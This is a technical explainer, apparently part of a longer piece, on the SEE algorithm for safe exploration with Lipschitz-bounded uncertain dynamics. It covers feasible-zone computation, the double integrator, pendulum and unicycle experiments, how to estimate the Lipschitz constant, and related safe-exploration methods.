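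Removing some possible next states can rule out others. Suppose a third pair is at distance 1 from the neighbour and distance 2 from the measured pair, with possible next states from −3 to 3. With L = 1.9, the measurement alone allows anything up to 3.8, so it removes none of them. But once the neighbour has only −1, 0 and 1 left, a next state of 3 is ruled out because it is 2 away from the nearest of these, and the limit is 1.9. The program therefore has to repeat its checks until no more next states are removed.

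An L that is too small can rule out the true next state. For example, if the neighbour's true next state is 2, the true constant is at least 2, and a program that uses 1.9 wrongly excludes that state. The model is then no longer well-calibrated, and a zone based on it may be unsafe.

### The least uncertain model

Yang and colleagues define the least uncertain model as what remains of f̂ after every justified removal. For each pair inside Z, the program keeps only the observed next state. For each pair outside Z, it removes a next state x′ unless some dynamics function gives x′ for that pair, stays within f̂ for all other pairs, and satisfies the Lipschitz limit everywhere.

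This can be treated as a graph problem. Each combination (x, u, x′) that the model allows is a point, and two points are connected if they belong to different state-action pairs and satisfy the limit L. If there are N pairs, a complete dynamics function is a set of N points, one for each pair, all connected to each other. Such a set is called an N-clique. A next state should stay in the model exactly when its point belongs to an N-clique.

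Deciding whether a graph contains a clique of a given size is NP-hard, and no known algorithm for it stays fast as the graph grows. Yang and colleagues also know of no fast algorithm for the graphs that arise from Lipschitz limits, but they do not prove that the problem is as hard on these graphs as on graphs in general.

Their practical algorithm uses a cheaper test that compares two pairs at a time. It removes a next state if some other pair has no possible next state compatible with it. This never removes anything that the full test would keep, but it can miss some removals. Suppose three pairs are each at distance 1 from the other two, L = 1, and their possible next states are as follows:

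| Pair | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| A | −2, 0, 2 |
| B | −2, 1 |
| C | −1, 2 |

If A leads to 0, B must lead to 1 and C to −1. But those values are 2 apart, so no valid function sends A to 0. The test that needs less computation still keeps 0, because 0 is compatible with one option for B and one for C, and the test doesn't check those two options against each other. Keeping impossible next states like this one can make the zone smaller than necessary, but not unsafe.

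Let M be the largest number of possible next states for any pair. Each round of the test compares at most NM next states with at most NM others. Every round except the last removes at least one next state, so there are at most about NM rounds and on the order of N³M³ comparisons in total. Halving the grid spacing for a machine with two state variables and one action multiplies N by about 8 and M by about 4, which raises this limit by a factor of about 33,000.

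### The alternating algorithm

SEE repeats three steps:

1. Compute the maximum feasible zone under the present model.
2. Measure the result of every state-action pair in that zone.
3. Remove next states outside the zone until the test finds no more to remove.

For the first step, Yang and colleagues use the constraint decay function for known dynamics but add a worst case over the possible next states:

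G(x, u) = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) γ · max over x′ in f̂(x, u) of min over u′ of G(x′, u′).

Here c(x) and γ have the same meaning as before, and the maximum feasible zone consists of the pairs with G = 0.

The zone never shrinks from one round to the next, because each round can only remove possible next states from the model, and a more precise model never has a smaller maximum feasible zone. On a finite grid, the process must stop because there are finitely many next states to remove. It stops at what Yang and colleagues call an equilibrium, where Z is the maximum feasible zone under f̂, and f̂ is the least uncertain model obtainable from the initial model and measurements in Z. The practical algorithm also stops, but it may stop before reaching an exact equilibrium because its test is weaker.

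An equilibrium can be much smaller than the true maximum feasible zone. The true maximum is always an equilibrium too, provided the initial model and L are valid. If the machine had measured every pair in it, the zone would be feasible under the resulting model, and no well-calibrated model has a larger feasible zone. So whenever the exact version of SEE stops before reaching the true maximum, there are at least two equilibria. SEE finds the smallest. Its first zone comes from the initial model alone, so it lies inside the zone of every equilibrium. Each later zone does too, because measurements from a smaller zone can't give a more precise model than measurements from a larger one that contains it.

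Even the exact version may not find everything that a cautious explorer could reach. The model lists the possible next states of each pair separately and doesn't record which of them could be true together, so the worst case can combine next states that no single dynamics function would produce. Similarly, the earlier car lost most of its zone because the model allowed its brakes to fail at every step, when they could fail only once. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) looks for policies that are safe under every complete dynamics function still consistent with the data. It uses probabilistic models and, like the later SEE, aims to learn as much about the dynamics as safe exploration permits.

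### The double integrator

Yang and colleagues first tested SEE on a double integrator, a mass on a line whose controller chooses its acceleration u. Its position p and velocity v change according to

p′ = p + v, v′ = v + u.

All values are whole numbers, with positions from −20 to 20, velocities from −15 to 15 and accelerations from −2 to 2. Leaving these ranges counts as a violation. Under these equations, 2,499 of the 6,355 state-action pairs form the maximum feasible zone.

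The initial model allowed every next state within a distance of 2 of the true one. The researchers also gave the program the exact dynamics for a small patch, which covered the states within 2 of the origin and accelerations of −1, 0 and 1. With the true Lipschitz constant of √3 (about 1.73), SEE reached 100 per cent recall in eight iterations.

They then changed one setting at a time. The pair counts in the table follow from the published recall and the size of the maximum feasible zone.

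| Setting | Iterations | Recall | Pairs in the final zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (L = 1.73) | 8 | 100% | 2,499 |
| L = 1.90 | 10 | 100% | 2,499 |
| L = 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% | 27 |
| L = 2.50 | 1 | 0.84% | 21 |
| Exact dynamics for one pair only | 1 | 0.04% | 1 |
| Exact patch with a radius of 1 | 2 | 0.44% | 11 |
| Exact patch with radii of 5 (states) and 2 (actions) | 5 | 100% | 2,499 |
| Initial uncertainty of 10 instead of 2 | 11 | 100% | 2,499 |

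The initial model alone gives a zone of 21 pairs, so under the default settings almost the whole zone came from data. Making the model five times as uncertain outside the patch only slowed the process. But when the program had the exact result of just one pair, staying at rest at the origin, the zone never grew beyond that pair.

At the end of the default run, the model still allowed an average of 5.6 wrong next states for each pair outside the maximum feasible zone. These errors didn't need to be corrected, because the actions in those pairs are unsafe anyway.

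Yang and colleagues attribute the small zones at high L to exploration ending early, but they don't explain why recall collapses between L = 1.90 and L = 2.00. Their equations suggest that the cause is the same as in the whole-number example. When the mass is at position 0 with velocity 1, the initial model allows 13 next states for an acceleration of −2. An acceleration of −1 is already known to lead to position 1 at rest, and the two actions are a distance of 1 apart. With L = 1.9, this narrows the 13 next states to seven. Six are already in the zone and the seventh can join in the same round, so the acceleration of −2 becomes part of the zone.

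With L = 2.0, an eighth next state, position 1 with velocity −2, also remains because it lies at a distance of exactly 2. It is not in the zone, so the program has to reject the action. This explains only one missing pair, and the idea that similar ties stop the rest of the expansion is an inference. But the reported recall of 1.08 per cent corresponds to 27 pairs, the same number as a hand calculation gives for L = 2.0.

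The sudden fall is therefore partly due to the grid's spacing. No two state-action pairs here are closer than 1, so a measurement at one pair constrains the next state of even its nearest neighbour only to within L. On a finer grid, measurements would constrain neighbouring pairs more tightly and SEE could probably tolerate a larger L, but the computation would take much longer.

### The pendulum and the unicycle

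The second test was a pendulum that had to stay within 0.5 radians of its resting angle and swing no faster than 2 radians per second. The grid had 21 angles, 21 angular velocities and seven torques, or 3,087 state-action pairs. Besides the overall constant L, the program used separate limits L_x for changes of state and L_u for changes of action.

| Setting | Iterations | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Default (L = 3, L_x = 3, L_u = 2) | 14 | 52.05% |
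| L = 4 | 1 | 8.55% |
| L_u = 3 | 5 | 9.88% |
| L_x = 4 | 14 | 52.05% |
| Initial uncertainty of 4 instead of 3 | 6 | 10.10% |
| Exact patch with a state radius of 4 instead of 3 | 7 | 62.71% |
| Exact patch with an action radius of 1 instead of 2 | 3 | 4.55% |

The run with L = 4 ended in its first iteration, so its recall of 8.55 per cent is for the zone obtained from the initial model alone. Under the default settings, data raised recall to about 52 per cent, which still left out nearly half of the maximum feasible zone.

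Yang and colleagues offer two possible causes for the missing part of the zone. The largest zone that safe exploration can reach from this starting point may be smaller than the true maximum, or the test that takes less computation may have kept next states that the full test would have removed. A better algorithm could correct only the second. The experiment doesn't distinguish between them, but a smaller version of the same task could, because the full test would be practical to run on it. The larger patch raised the recall by more than ten percentage points, so at least part of the missing zone depended on the information given to the program at the start.

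An initial uncertainty of 10 did no harm in the double integrator, but here an increase from 3 to 4 cut the recall to about a fifth. The amount of prior knowledge needed for one machine is therefore hard to predict from another.

The third test used a unicycle, a simple vehicle that moved at a constant 1 m/s, could only steer, and had to avoid a rectangular obstacle. Its state had three variables, two for position and one for heading, and the grid had 35,805 state-action pairs. The researchers did not give the program an exactly known patch. SEE reached a recall of 95.78 per cent in ten iterations.

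The zone grew from the right-hand edge of the grid, because vehicles there had already passed the obstacle and were driving away from it. It then spread left to states where the vehicle still had to pass the obstacle. All headings on the grid were within 45 degrees of straight ahead, so every vehicle crossed the grid in about a dozen steps. This makes the task easier than the other two, in which the machine had to stay within its limits indefinitely.

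SEE caused no constraint violations in any of the tests. The tests show how much data can add to the zone that a rough model provides, but they included no hand-designed filter, so they don't show how SEE's zone would compare with a competent designer's. A fair comparison would give the designer the same initial model, because a barrier written with exact knowledge of the double integrator would start with far more information than SEE had.

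### What the designer has to supply

Although SEE doesn't need a hand-written barrier, its guarantee depends on five kinds of information:

- **A model that contains the truth.** The initial model has to be well-calibrated.
- **A starting zone.** The initial model has to be precise enough somewhere for at least one feasible pair to exist.
- **A valid L.** The constant has to be at least as large as the true one.
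- **The constraint function.** SEE takes h as given, so it can't discover a hazard that nobody wrote down.
- **Measurements from inside the zone.** The algorithm uses an exact result for every pair there.

For a robot with known equations, Yang and colleagues suggest building the initial model from ranges for uncertain quantities such as mass, friction and damping. Without such equations, a designer could use a Gaussian process or a group of neural networks trained on earlier data. The set would then contain the true dynamics only with high probability, so the safety guarantee would also be probabilistic.

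In the double integrator test, the initial sets were centred on the true next states. A designer who doesn't know the dynamics can't centre them this way, and may need larger sets to be sure of including those states.

Yang and colleagues also describe a case in which the zone stays safe even though the model misses the truth. The worst next state in the model has to be at least as dangerous as the real one:

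max over x′ in f̂(x, u) of min over u′ of G(x′, u′) ≥ min over u′ of G(f(x, u), u′).

A higher G means an earlier violation. (The sentence that introduces this inequality in the paper has it the wrong way round.) Suppose a designer believes that a car's brakes deliver between 6 and 8 m/s², but they actually deliver 10. The model is wrong, but a filter that allows for 6 is still safe. This helps when the error is known to be on the cautious side, but checking the inequality generally requires the true dynamics. The inequality also has to hold after every round of removals, and a measurement that conflicts with a wrong model can lead the program to remove the next states that made the model cautious.

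### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

The constant L is the hardest of these to supply. In the double integrator test, L had to be at least its true value of 1.73. The zone grew when the estimate was 10 per cent too high, but not when it was 2.00, about 16 per cent too high.

Yang and colleagues recommend starting with an overestimate of L and lowering it until exploration gives a reasonable result, without going below the true value. But a growing zone doesn't show when L has become too small. Sometimes the removals leave a pair with no possible next state, which can't happen if L and the initial model are valid. A program has to flag this as an error. Otherwise it would count the pair as safe, since none of the pair's possible next states lies outside the zone. An L that is too small can also go undetected. In the whole-number example, L = 1.9 removes a true next state of 2 and leaves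 three plausible wrong ones.

Measurements can prove that L is too small, but not that it is large enough, because the dynamics may change faster somewhere the machine hasn't been. Any two transitions give a slope, which is the distance between their next states divided by the distance between the pairs, and L can't be less than the steepest slope. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, explains that an upper bound on L can't be estimated without sampling every point, and constructs a lower confidence bound instead. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) describes the same weakness in an estimator based on measured slopes, which approaches the true constant as the data grow without limit but doesn't give an upper bound from any finite sample.

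Yang and colleagues suggest a statistical method, published by Wood and Zhang in 1996, for estimating how steep the unseen slopes could be. It draws a batch of transition pairs from recorded data, finds the steepest slope, and repeats this many times. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve with an upper limit, to these steepest slopes and uses the limit as the estimate of L. The estimate can still be too low, and it depends on where the recorded data came from.

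Some methods offer a guarantee with high probability, but it usually applies to data drawn in the same way as the sample. In *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020), the required sample size is

n ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ),

where ε is the share of cases that may break the estimated limit and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 300 samples are enough. But a machine that explores safely can only draw samples from inside its zone, while SEE uses L to make predictions about the outside. A car that has driven only on dry roads could collect thousands of samples without learning how abruptly its braking changes on ice.

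*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) uses archived data to estimate L with high probability, which helps if the archive covers the conditions the machine will meet later. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows that, whatever the function, the constant becomes harder to estimate as the number of dimensions grows, so adding state variables makes the task harder.

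A designer who knows the machine's equations can calculate L instead, as Yang and colleagues did for the double integrator. If only the mass is uncertain, calculating L across the range of possible masses is enough. But the equations are then more informative than L, because a single exact measurement could determine the mass and therefore the machine's behaviour everywhere. The Lipschitz assumption is most useful when no such equations are available, but that is also when a value for L is hardest to justify.

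One way to use partial knowledge of the dynamics is to apply the Lipschitz limit to the model's error instead of to the dynamics. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) estimates a Lipschitz constant for the difference between a learned model and the true dynamics, and uses it to find the region where that difference stays below a chosen size. If the model is good, the difference may vary much less than the dynamics do, so each measurement would rule out more possibilities. The guarantee is probabilistic because the constant is estimated from samples.

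### Exploring without restarts

SEE assumes that researchers can start a run in any state they choose, which is easy in a simulator. A real car has to reach 20 m/s at 25 m from a wall before researchers can measure one braking action there, and measuring all 2,499 pairs of even the small double integrator would take many such setup runs.

*Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019), which Yang and colleagues do not cite, presents an earlier algorithm that needs no restarts. It also starts from a small safe set and uses Lipschitz limits to rule out next states of a deterministic system with unknown dynamics. It counts a state as safe if the robot can certainly return from it to the starting set, so it needs no separate constraint function. However, it requires knowing in advance how to move between all the states in the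 starting set.

The robot reaches each new experiment through transitions it has already tried, then takes one action whose result is uncertain but whose possible results are all safe. To choose the experiment, the program calculates how many possible next states each candidate is expected to rule out across all state-action pairs, then divides by the number of actions needed to reach and perform it.

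Bıyık and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots that jumped along a line, one on muddy ground and one on hills. Their algorithm enlarged the safe set more efficiently than a greedy algorithm, which always chose the action expected to enlarge the set most. On the hills, the greedy algorithm expanded towards one side and got stuck near the edge for the rest of a 2,000-action run. No method found the whole safe set on the hills within 600 actions.

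This need not contradict Turchetta and colleagues, whose rover did worse when it simply went to the most uncertain safe place. Bıyık and colleagues also count how much a measurement would reveal about other states and actions, including those outside the safe set. By the corollary, only information about state-action pairs outside the zone can enlarge it.

Without restarts, a robot may also enter a part of the zone that it can't leave, like the rover's crater, even if it stays safe there. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) therefore defines safety as the ability to return, and proves that finding all the policies that guarantee this is NP-hard. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) requires each run to end, with high probability, in a region from which the experiment can start again. Applying either rule to SEE would preserve safety, but the robot might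 be unable to measure every pair in its zone, so exploration could stop earlier.

### Separate safe regions, noise and larger machines

The maximum feasible zone can consist of separate parts. For example, a rover may be safe on either of two plateaus but have no safe route between them. Yang and colleagues expect SEE to find only the part that contains its starting zone, so exploring another part would require starting again inside it. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* has the same limitation, because executing only safe policies can't reveal a disconnected set of safe policies. Even within one connected region, a machine may be unable to get close enough to the edge to learn what lies beyond it. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) proves that its algorithm explores everything it safely can, but the proof assumes that the machine doesn't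 have this problem.

Noise would weaken the most powerful step in SEE. If the same action can lead to several next states, one measurement no longer reduces the set of possible next states to one. Bıyık and colleagues expect that their own algorithm would lose its strict guarantee if it were extended to random dynamics or allowed to learn the Lipschitz constants as it runs.

The grid is the main obstacle for larger machines. The practical algorithm has to visit every state-action pair, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too demanding with many state variables or a fine grid. Bıyık and colleagues point out that the boundary grows exponentially with the number of state variables. An algorithm that uses only Lipschitz limits has to explore the whole boundary because it has no formula for predicting one part from another.

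*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) uses Gaussian processes and avoids storing a complicated set of states in continuous spaces by calculating whether a state is safe only when needed. To make this practical, it relaxes the requirement that the machine can always return. Yang and colleagues propose replacing their tables with neural networks, one to estimate G and another to predict whether a given next state is possible. They have not tested this, and it would bring back the problem of checking a learned boundary, since a network that wrongly ruled out the true next state would make the model unsafe in the same way as an L that is too small.
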